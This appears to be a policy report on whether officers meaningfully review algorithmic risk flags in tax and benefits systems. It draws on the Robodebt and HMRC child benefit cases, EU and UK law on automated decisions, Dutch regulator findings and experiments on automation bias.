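An officer who can tell that a flag is wrong may still follow it, because dropping it takes effort and carries a risk of blame. If an auditor later finds unpaid tax in a return that the officer dropped, the file shows who dropped it. If the officer instead sends a needless letter about a correct return, the taxpayer usually supplies the documents, the officer closes the case, and nobody holds the officer responsible for the taxpayer's lost time.

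### When following the flag is the safest choice

The following calculation uses invented numbers and measures every burden on the officer in minutes of the officer's time. After reading a flagged return, the officer can either follow the flag by spending 30 minutes sending a standard letter and checking the reply, or drop it by spending 25 minutes on an override form.

If a dropped return contains an error, there is a one-in-five chance that someone discovers it. The officer dreads that as much as 600 minutes of extra work, so a missed error counts as 120 minutes on average. A needless letter leads to a complaint against the officer one time in 100. A complaint counts as 200 minutes, so a needless letter counts as 2 minutes on average.

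If q is the officer's estimate of the chance that the return contains an error, dropping the flag costs 25 + 120q minutes and following it costs 30 + 2(1 − q). Dropping it is cheaper only if

q < (30 − 25 + 2) / (120 + 2) ≈ 5.7%

The officer therefore has to be more than 94% sure that the return is correct. In the earlier example, 22% of flagged returns contained an error, so the officer starts out 78% sure. An officer who has read the return and is now 90% sure will still send the letter.

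| Change to the example | Dropping the flag is the safer choice if the chance of an error is |
| --- | --- |
| None | below 5.7% |
| The override form takes 10 minutes longer | never |
| A completed check counts towards a target, which is worth 10 minutes to the officer | never |
| A needless check costs the officer as much as a missed error | below 52% |
| Following the flag means a 30-hour audit | always |

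In the second and third rows, the officer would follow the flag even if certain it was wrong. A target has this effect only if dropped flags don't count towards it. If the authority counted closed cases of any kind, and dropping flags was quicker than following them, the same target would push officers to drop too many.

Equal blame isn't ideal either. With a threshold of 52%, an officer could safely drop an average flagged return without finding anything in its favour, and would let many errors through. The last row is closer to the audit programme in Senegal, where inspectors could avoid a long audit by not starting it.

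Officers don't always choose what is safest for themselves. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, though turning a case away also saved the county an investigation.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. The department compared the income people declared with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. It had made this comparison for years, but officers used to investigate the differences before the department claimed money back.

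*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017) reports that the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and that officers investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer used legal powers to get pay details from the employer.

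Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before. It stopped asking employers about people's pay and used a program to send the letters and calculate the debts. People had to go online to confirm or correct the tax office's figure for their income. If they didn't reply or left gaps, the program spread that figure evenly over the period of employment.

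Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer reported $13,000 for the year, averaging assigned the student an income of $500 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The student then seemed to have hidden income and to owe a debt. Under Australian law, entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight.

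The Robodebt Scheme had moved the burden of proof to the recipient. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), notes that people had to document earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect to calculate most debts by averaging.

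*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, from AIhub (2023), quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase. But from July 2015, before the online system existed, the department's officers had applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies.

Colleen Taylor, one of the department's compliance officers, saw what was wrong with averaging but had no power to change it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that she wrote to her supervisor and the compliance help desk in early 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to the head of the department, but averaging continued until November 2019.

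Other staff had the same problem. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint from January 2017 that officers could not check the program's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The department publicly called the claims incorrect. The Royal Commission disagreed, pointing out that the department itself had found it necessary to add a manual check.

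Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance at the department, told the Royal Commission that senior staff resisted overhauling the scheme because the government's budget required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to Robodebt overhaul*, 2022). The Royal Commission found that decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A debt that was too high therefore counted as a better result than an accurate one.

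It is less clear whether individual officers had targets. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer on an external contract describes a quota of three finished reviews a day and 15 a week. Whistleblowers said this pressure led staff to cut corners. The department denied that staff had to finish a set number of reviews.

If the quota of three reviews a day existed, it left about two and a half hours for each review, which could cover years of fortnightly earnings. It would also have discouraged officers from asking an employer for records, since a case waiting for a reply doesn't count as finished. Even at that rate, the planned 783,000 reviews would have kept about 1,200 officers busy for a year, so the department could not have completed them with the old checks and a similar number of staff.

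In 2017 the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. It found that about 20% of the people contacted had no debt, the same share as under the old manual process. The Royal Commission later found that government departments had misled the Ombudsman and concealed legal advice.

The 20% figure also does not measure the size of the debts. The Ombudsman describes the case of Ms C, whose debt fell from $4,386 to $508 when staff reassessed it manually. Because she still owed something, her case would count as a successful detection, even though the first debt was more than eight times the reassessed amount.

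The government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

### The HMRC child benefit checks

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families in the UK. Parents who move abroad usually stop being eligible, but some don't report the move. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office compare HMRC's claimant records with information from airlines and identify people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Airlines send this information before departure, so someone who cancels a trip at the last minute can appear to have left.

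In a 2024 pilot, experienced compliance officers first looked for evidence that each claimant still had a job in the UK. They used records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. The National Audit Office (2026), in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, found that this check removed about one match in eight. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It concluded that 61% were ineligible.

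HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025 but moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, after it had stopped the payments. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2025), the government said this was to "streamline the process". HMRC told the National Audit Office that the experienced officers it had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and decided the check was too complicated for them. Checking PAYE records takes judgement, because a payment in them may be a pension, or the employer may have sent the person abroad.

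Staff agreed to the change at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC also began sending a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Home Office search now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

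HMRC said that it didn't automate any of these decisions and that staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance. As in the Dutch childcare benefits case, having a person handle the file did not protect the family. Without the PAYE check, staff had little to compare with the travel record.

They also had little time. HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week at first, but 5,240 in the week of 20 October. The government had announced funding for 180 extra counter-fraud staff. Even if all of them had worked on nothing else, each would have had 29 new families that week, or a little over an hour per family, with no time for the more than 16,000 enquiries already open.

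HMRC suspended payments to about 23,800 families. By 27 July 2026, it had confirmed about 14,400 of them as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to figures its chief executive gave to parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). So 61% of the suspensions in closed cases were wrong, compared with 39% in the pilot.

Other published figures differ. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported a higher number in January 2026. HMRC corrected its data in March after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office's news release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible families. That figure seems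 to leave out 5,327 cases that HMRC cleared with a later PAYE check.

The 61% is uncertain. From October 2025, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. But it also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families under enquiry (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out from a local airport and return through Ireland, crossing a land border where no airline records them. An officer who knew the area could have recognised this pattern at once.

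HMRC's measures gave it little reason to worry about wrong suspensions. It tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure of what claimants went through. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families waited on average to get their payments back. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, while it estimated the savings at £60 million. HMRC as a whole faced the same imbalance in blame as a single officer, at least until newspapers and members of parliament took up the families' complaints.

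### Whether more time and authority would help

HMRC's figures allow a rough estimate of how many families the missing check would have protected. In autumn 2025, HMRC trained the new staff to carry out a simplified PAYE check, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments. If staff had done this check before HMRC suspended payments, those families would not have lost any money. They made up 38% of the eligible families that HMRC had identified by April 2026. HMRC would still have suspended payments to the other 8,829. The simplified check was also more lenient than the original, so it may have cleared some people who had moved away.

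The missing check explains only part of the difference from the pilot. Without that check, 46% of the pilot's suspensions would have been wrong, still well below 61%. The longer search period and the easier rules for confirming eligibility probably explain some of the rest.

HMRC restarted the exercise much more carefully in March 2026. It did the PAYE check first and gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It began with only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. By 27 July, almost half of the roughly 650 closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout.

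This is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that officers made better decisions. HMRC also improved the selection by adding ferry and rail data and leaving out several groups, including people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. It had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries, and early figures can be far from the final ones. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November to 41% by February because ineligible cases took longer to close.

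More time alone would not have solved the problem in Australia. Officers in the manual phase could listen to people who made contact and help them find evidence, which the Ombudsman considered an important difference from the online system. But Taylor's complaint dates from that phase. With an extra hour per case, an officer could have found more evidence that there was no debt, but the department could still have told them to ignore it. Officers needed the authority to stop a debt, which the law also requires a reviewer to have.

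Officers also need skill to use their authority, however. HMRC's temporary staff never had the experience to judge a PAYE record, but experienced officers can lose such skills too. An officer who once asked employers for pay records and now only processes replies to standard letters gets no practice in spotting a misleading record. After a few years, the agency may have nobody on the team who can do the check it wants to bring back. This is plausible, but nobody measured it in either case. HMRC's quick training suggests that staff can learn at least a simple version of a check within weeks.

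Both cases concern benefits. The best evidence on tax inspectors who work from a central list is still the Senegalese audit programme, where extra information about the firms led to more audits but not to more detected evasion. The information saved inspectors some preparation, but they still had the same amount of time for each audit and faced the same consequences if they dropped a case.

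## What the law counts as meaningful human intervention

EU law restricts decisions made by a computer alone, so an authority may need an officer to review its algorithm's selections for their use to be lawful. Regulators and courts ask not only whether an officer was involved, but also whether the officer could change the outcome and really considered doing so.

### Decisions by a computer alone

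Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A tax assessment has legal effects because it creates a debt. The article describes a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban, so an authority can breach it even if nobody complains.

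The ban does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if national law permits the decision and protects the person's rights. Dutch law exempts public bodies from the ban, but not for decisions based on profiling. Most of the sampled Dutch rules for selecting returns are profiling, so the exemption covers little of what happens to a taxpayer because of a flag.

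Under the European data protection regulators' 2018 guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if employees routinely apply computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rules on such decisions just by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Meaningful human intervention requires someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

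The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar line in a 2023 case about Uber. According to Pels Rijcken, the law firm that advises the Dutch state, Uber's software sent a signal when a driver was repeatedly involved in cancelled rides within a short time. Uber treated this as a possible sign of fraud, and said that its staff reviewed cases before it blocked drivers' accounts. The court held that Uber had not shown this review was much more than symbolic. A tax authority could lose for the same reason if it relied on an officer's name in the file as proof of review.

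### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

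The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's decision counted, because they would have to ask the bank for an explanation when only SCHUFA knew how the score worked. The Dutch childcare officers were in much the same position as the bank, although they and the model's builders worked for the same authority.

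The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. It also had no reason to consider scores that the same authority produces and uses. Still, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used the judgment when it advised the Dutch government on tax selection in October 2024. The regulator read the judgment as covering a score that a bank almost always follows and that therefore decides the outcome in practice.

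If officers almost always follow a flag, the legal result depends on what they do when they follow it.

| What nearly always follows the flag | Effect on the person | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer compares the return with data on file | None, if the figures match | No |
| The officer asks for documents | Some time and effort | No |
| The officer makes an unannounced home visit | A serious intrusion | Yes, if the computer in effect decides |
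| The officer stops a benefit | Loss of income | Yes, if the officer adds nothing to the flag |
| The officer raises the tax without checking the facts | A larger debt | Yes |

A high correction rate doesn't by itself prove that officers are deferring to flags. But suppose the authority knows from independent checks that only 22% of flagged returns contain an error, and officers correct 60% of all flagged returns. At least 38 of every 100 flagged returns are then wrongly corrected, which is good evidence that officers draw strongly on the flag. A correction rate of 22% would be less informative, since officers could still be correcting the wrong returns.

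An authority in the EU would find it difficult to defend checks like HMRC's on child benefit. Staff suspended each payment by hand, but they had so little to compare with the travel record that a court could reasonably find that the match had determined the suspension. The authority could reply that a suspension is temporary and that it later pays any arrears, but a low-income family may not be able to wait.

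The Dutch childcare model might also fall under the ban today. In 2020 the officers' review was enough to keep it outside the ban, though those officers did not know how the selection worked. In its 2024 advice, the regulator said that human intervention is not meaningful if the officer lacks that knowledge.

### The Dutch regulator's five conditions

The regulator gave that advice at the request of the finance ministry, which wanted to know whether it needed a new law for the way it selects tax returns. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens interprets "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for a person. A flag is therefore already a decision, and the officer has to stand between the flag and its consequences. In the regulator's view, an authority can use automated risk selection without a specific law if it meets five conditions:

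1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out enough about the risk selection.

Only the condition on human intervention depends on the officer who handles the case. The regulator is stricter about the selection rules themselves, which it wants to rest on relevant, validated statistical research. The authority may not use criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because a taxpayer could not prove discrimination in court. Careful review by an officer doesn't remove this problem.

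The regulator is much more lenient about the burden of a check. It does not regard the time and effort of an ordinary check, the duty to supply documents or a later assessment as significant effects, even in combination. Nor does it count an officer's review of the whole return, a full audit of a business's books or a higher chance that the officer will find a mistake. The regulator reasons that anyone who files a return can expect a check, and that a correct assessment only applies the rules that hold for everyone in the same position.

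This is reasonable for a request for a mortgage statement. It is harder to accept for a full audit, which could take weeks of a self-employed person's time even if the books are correct. The regulator reasons that people can foresee a check, but they cannot foresee being in a group that a badly chosen rule singles out.

The regulator limits this leniency. Full checks year after year can become a significant effect, as can a selection that the authority automatically shares with other bodies. Rules that make certain groups substantially more likely to face corrections and investigations can also count, if the effects are serious enough. Such effects only have to be possible, so a taxpayer doesn't have to show that they have already happened. Rules that select people because of earlier corrections need particular care, since one flag can lead to more. The regulator wants the authority to change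 or drop rules that have this effect.

Under this advice, taxpayers whose returns are not flagged can lawfully get an assessment that nobody has looked at. The assessment has legal effects, but the authority bases it on the figures in the return or on facts it already holds. The profile doesn't affect the amount, so the Dutch exemption applies.

If an officer who understands the selection checks a flagged return, the assessment falls outside Article 22 because a person has intervened. But if the computer in effect decides that there will be a home visit, and the officer doesn't know how it reached that decision, the decision is still fully automated.

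The regulator's later standard, an understanding "in outline", is more practical but could require very little. A childcare officer might have learned that the model looked for applications resembling earlier incorrect ones, without learning that nationality was one of the indicators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also wants officers to be able to consider a person's circumstances. It refers the tax authority to its own guidance on meaningful human intervention, which covers the person, the technology and its design, the process, and governance.

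In 2024 the regulator wrote that consequences may follow only after a person has intervened. A year later, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) limited this condition to "significant consequences". The regulator does not consider an ordinary letter asking for documents significant, so the tax authority can send one without a meaningful review. Article 22 therefore gives a wrongly flagged taxpayer some protection against a wrong assessment, but almost none against the trouble of proving that the return was correct.

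### How far the ban reaches

The state's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, had taken a broader view of the ban seven months earlier. They counted income and deductions among the "personal aspects" that an authority evaluates when it profiles someone, and pointed out that profiling can occur even when a human is involved. If a decision based on profiling has legal or significant effects, the authority would need a specific law that permits it. The regulator agreed that the selection rules often count as profiling, but thought they had significant effects on people much less often.

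The ban in Article 22 covers decisions based on solely automated processing, "including" profiling, which makes profiling one kind of automated processing. At one point the law firm writes "or" profiling instead. If profiling were a separate ground, the ban could also cover decisions that an officer had reviewed. The regulator's reading fits the wording of Article 22 better.

The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, wrote in *PID Selectie-instrumenten* that after the regulator's advice, its checks would in principle need no further legal basis, though they would need safeguards. On the broader view, parliament might have had to debate which of these selections to permit and pass a law for some of them. The regulator's view avoids this but makes the legality of many instruments depend on whether officers' reviews are meaningful.

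A provision in Dutch law leaves it to each public body to take suitable measures when it automates decisions. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considers this provision invalid under EU law because it lets public bodies write the safeguards that should bind them. But for automated tax assessments, the regulator found enough protection in general administrative law, which requires authorities to give reasons and lets people challenge a decision.

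In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. The Los Angeles experiment, in which caseworkers followed wrong suggestions on questions they would otherwise have found easy, supports his first claim. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who often resisted wrong scores, are evidence against it. His criticism is therefore a stronger argument against relying on human review alone than against having it at all.

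### What the regulator found at the Dutch tax authority

In March 2025 the regulator asked the Belastingdienst for details of all its selection instruments. Worried by the answers, the regulator sent a formal letter in August, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), urging the Belastingdienst to draw up a plan for testing the instruments. The letter's annex gives the main findings.

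| Finding | Share of the more than 100 instruments |
| --- | --- |
| Selection criteria come from general experience | 40% |
| Nobody recorded where the criteria came from | Almost 15% |
| Criteria come from statistical analysis | Less than 10% |
| Belastingdienst reports human intervention | More than 75% |
| Belastingdienst reports no human intervention | Almost 15% |
| Belastingdienst has assessed the data protection risks of the process | Less than 10% |
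| Belastingdienst has assessed the effects on human rights | None |

For the remaining instruments, the Belastingdienst did not know whether a person intervened. It also did not know, or did not say, how many rules were in over a quarter of its instruments. The oldest instrument still in use dates from the mid-1990s.

These figures are rough. Some departments seem to have classified the judgement of an expert panel as "general experience", while others called it a scientific or legal basis. The Belastingdienst later said it had more documentation, but some of this was unfinished or not yet in use, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not take it into account. A lack of human intervention also does not by itself make an instrument unlawful, because Article 22 does not require intervention if the eventual decision has no legal or significant effect.

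The instruments without human intervention are therefore not necessarily the biggest problem. The regulator told the Belastingdienst to find out whether the human reviews it reports are meaningful. This will be difficult for the instruments whose criteria nobody documented, because an officer can learn what such an instrument selects, but the Belastingdienst has no record of why.

The two sides used different terms. The Belastingdienst preferred "meaningful human contribution" for an officer's work before a decision, to distinguish it from the human review that someone can request afterwards. The distinction is useful because a review on request helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

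In September 2025 the junior finance minister sent parliament the regulator's letter with a response. The regulator had placed the Belastingdienst under special supervision in 2024. According to *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2025), the purpose was to guide the tax authority as well as assess it.

The Belastingdienst delivered its plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten*, on 1 December 2025, the day it was due. The plan excludes any repair of past decisions that relied on instruments that fail the new tests, so someone whom an unlawful rule singled out years ago gets nothing under it, even if the Belastingdienst now drops the rule. It also excludes Toeslagen, the benefits organisation that ran the childcare model.

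In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called the plan "a solid basis" but said its success would depend on how the Belastingdienst carried it out. It warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement, and said it would pay special attention to the selection of vulnerable groups for extra checks. It had also asked the Belastingdienst why some instruments had priority over others, which the plan did not always make clear. The Belastingdienst replied that it still had to work this out internally.

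One obstacle was that tests for discrimination may need data on characteristics such as health or ethnicity, which the law protects especially strictly. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the regulator decided the Belastingdienst could temporarily use such data for these tests if it already held the data lawfully and the tests strictly required them. The Belastingdienst may not correct a bias simply by adding the protected characteristic to the instrument as a weighted factor.

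The regulator published its overall verdict in November 2026. The Belastingdienst failed on ten of the twelve points examined and could not show that meaningful human intervention was taking place, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It was also doing too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. In the letter accompanying the report, included in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), the responsible minister called the report sharp and said it gave a clear picture. A Belastingdienst spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

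Many officers may check returns carefully even if the authority can't show that their reviews are meaningful. But the GDPR requires an authority to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so careful reviews that leave no evidence don't help it much in law. Dagblad010 also reports that the authority doesn't have enough systems to log who views which data. Such logs could help to show whether an officer had opened the relevant records before making a correction.

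### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is more explicit about the psychology of review. Article 14 requires companies and agencies that develop high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, an agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

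Awareness of automation errors is a modest goal. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about these errors helped them resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the computer had missed.

Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most tools that select people for tax audits. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and ordinary tax administration is not among them. The law enforcement category is the most likely to cover these tools, but under one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, AI systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A tool that helps a fiscal investigation service build a criminal case could still qualify.

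Many selection instruments are not AI under the Act. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and another recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that only a small number of the Dutch tax instruments had used machine learning to set their criteria or weights. The rest may still be profiling under the GDPR, which would then cover far more of the instruments than the Act does.

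The Act treats benefits differently. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An authority might argue that its risk score only helps prepare an officer's decision, but the Act's exception for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people. A learned model like the one in the childcare scandal would therefore probably count as high-risk, while a similar model that selects tax returns would not. This difference is hard to justify from the point of view of someone who has to repay €30,000 to either office.

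The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems in use before the rules start to apply, unless they change the design significantly. Until the rules apply, people who want to challenge an officer's review of a benefits score must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

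### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

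The Act writes a test of meaningful involvement into law but reduces the consequences of failing it. British authorities used to need one of a few specific grounds to let a computer take a significant decision alone. They can now generally do so if they inform the person, let the person respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For most other decisions, a finding that an officer's review was not meaningful entitles the person to these safeguards but doesn't make the automation unlawful.

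HMRC suspended the child benefit payments in autumn 2025, before the new rules took effect. If it did the same today, a parent could argue that staff who followed guidance without looking at payroll records were not meaningfully involved. Even if the parent won that argument, HMRC could answer that its letters had explained the suspension and invited a reply. The new rules don't clearly require it to wait for that reply before stopping payments.

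A parent could instead ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. English law has no special rule about deferring to an algorithm, but courts have long dealt with officials who let someone else decide. In the Lavender case of 1970, a planning minister had refused permission to extract gravel under a policy of not granting it if the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A court could apply the same reasoning to an officer who treats a risk score as final.

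An authority would probably reply that the score is a form of its own policy and not someone else's decision. The House of Lords accepted in the British Oxygen case that a public body may follow a policy, as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An officer who suspends every flagged payment but takes the family's reply seriously might pass this test. One whose managers say to ignore evidence, as a compliance officer in the Robodebt scheme complained, would fail it. (Robodebt was an Australian scheme, so the comparison only illustrates the principle.)

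English courts also expect officials to take reasonable steps to find the relevant facts. This may be the parents' best argument, because HMRC already held payroll records that could have cleared thousands of them before it stopped their payments. But it would still be hard to win, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its enquiries were sufficient, and HMRC had at least asked the families for evidence.

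The Bridges case concerns the authority's duties more than the individual officer's. South Wales Police used facial recognition in public places, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this check did not fulfil the force's duty to consider equality, because the force had never properly established whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. A tax or benefits authority that relies only on its officers' checks to answer concerns about bias could lose on the same ground.

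Few taxpayers are likely to get that far. HMRC doesn't have to give a reason for opening an enquiry into a tax return, so a taxpayer may never learn that a score prompted it. Claimants normally have to apply for judicial review within three months, and the file may show only that an officer made the decision. A taxpayer who disputes the amount usually appeals to a tax tribunal instead. The tribunal works out how much tax is due, so if HMRC's figure is right, it matters little whether the officer reached it by checking the records or trusting the flag.

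## Whether officers should see the score and its reasons

Regulators want officers to understand how an algorithm selects returns, but an officer who sees a flag may judge the return less fairly. An authority can explain the flag so that the officer can test it, or blind the officer by withholding the score or even the fact that an algorithm flagged the case.

If officers can see that an algorithm flagged a home buyer's first mortgage deduction, they can check it within minutes, but may then overlook undeclared rent from a lodger. Hiding the flag gives them more reason to read the whole return, but they then can't warn anyone that the rule behind it is out of date.

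### What Dutch public bodies tell their staff

Some Dutch public bodies explain their selections to staff, and others deliberately don't. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, approached 86 members of a network of public service providers, received 36 complete questionnaires and held group interviews with eleven bodies. Fifty bodies, including some that didn't complete the questionnaire, answered whether they use automated risk selection. Of these, 22% said yes and 10% didn't know.

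Most of the bodies described their instruments as simple decision trees, which they could easily show to staff. Some withhold the tree so that it doesn't prejudice the employees who assess whether an application is lawful. One body uses an algorithm to find clients who may need extra support. Its advisers don't see the score or know which clients the body added to the list at random.

Another body admitted that its staff get no explanation of what the system has done, and that this falls just short of what the regulator asks for. These staff may know as little as the advisers who don't see the score, but nobody at the body described the lack of explanation as a way to protect their judgement.

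Many of the bodies said a risk score has no effect on how staff handle a file. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not observe anyone at work. The interviewees included people who develop the instruments, and the network that commissioned the study represents the bodies being studied. Drouen and colleagues also warn that the low response makes the survey results only indicative. The study shows that some bodies find blinding workable, but it does not show that blinding improves their decisions.

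### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An experiment on government decisions gives some support for explaining an algorithm's suggestions. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) had participants grant or refuse 30 Dutch asylum and residence applications. Participants worked without help, with suggestions from written rules they could read, or with suggestions from a machine-learning model that displayed only its level of certainty. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

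| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No suggestion | Learned model | Readable rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Participants with experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Readable rules led to about one more correct decision in 30 than the learned model did, while experience added more than three. An authority might therefore gain more by giving difficult cases to experienced officers than by improving the explanations.

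Most participants were master's students, though, and the "experienced" participants included international students who had once applied for a visa. The rules and the model made different kinds of mistakes, and the rules' mistakes may have been easier to spot. Unlike tax officers, participants could not investigate a case further when in doubt.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations made people follow advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Others also saw plain-language explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of data. The last row of the table is a calculation of what would happen if people responded the same way to advice that was right only 22% of the time, like the flags in the earlier invented example.

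| | Overall recommendation only | With separate recommendations and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately, with advice right 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Responded appropriately, with advice right 22% of the time | 49% | 45% |

The extra information improved decisions in the experiment only because the AI was usually right. Participants did not get better at telling good advice from bad. With these figures, the extra information helps if the advice is right more than about 47% of the time and does harm below that rate. Many officers may read a flag as a sign that something is wrong, even though it doesn't include a recommended decision.

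Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a reason explanations can backfire. Their 200 participants judged whether cars cost more or less than $15,000, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half of them also saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. Participants who found the AI more transparent tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Each belief was associated with giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. Transparency also had a direct effect in the opposite direction, but it was smaller than the combined effect through the two beliefs.

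This is plausible and fits with how blame affects officers, since someone who can blame the system has less reason to check it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They could not assign how transparent people found the AI, and the explanations increased that only slightly. People who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to call it transparent.

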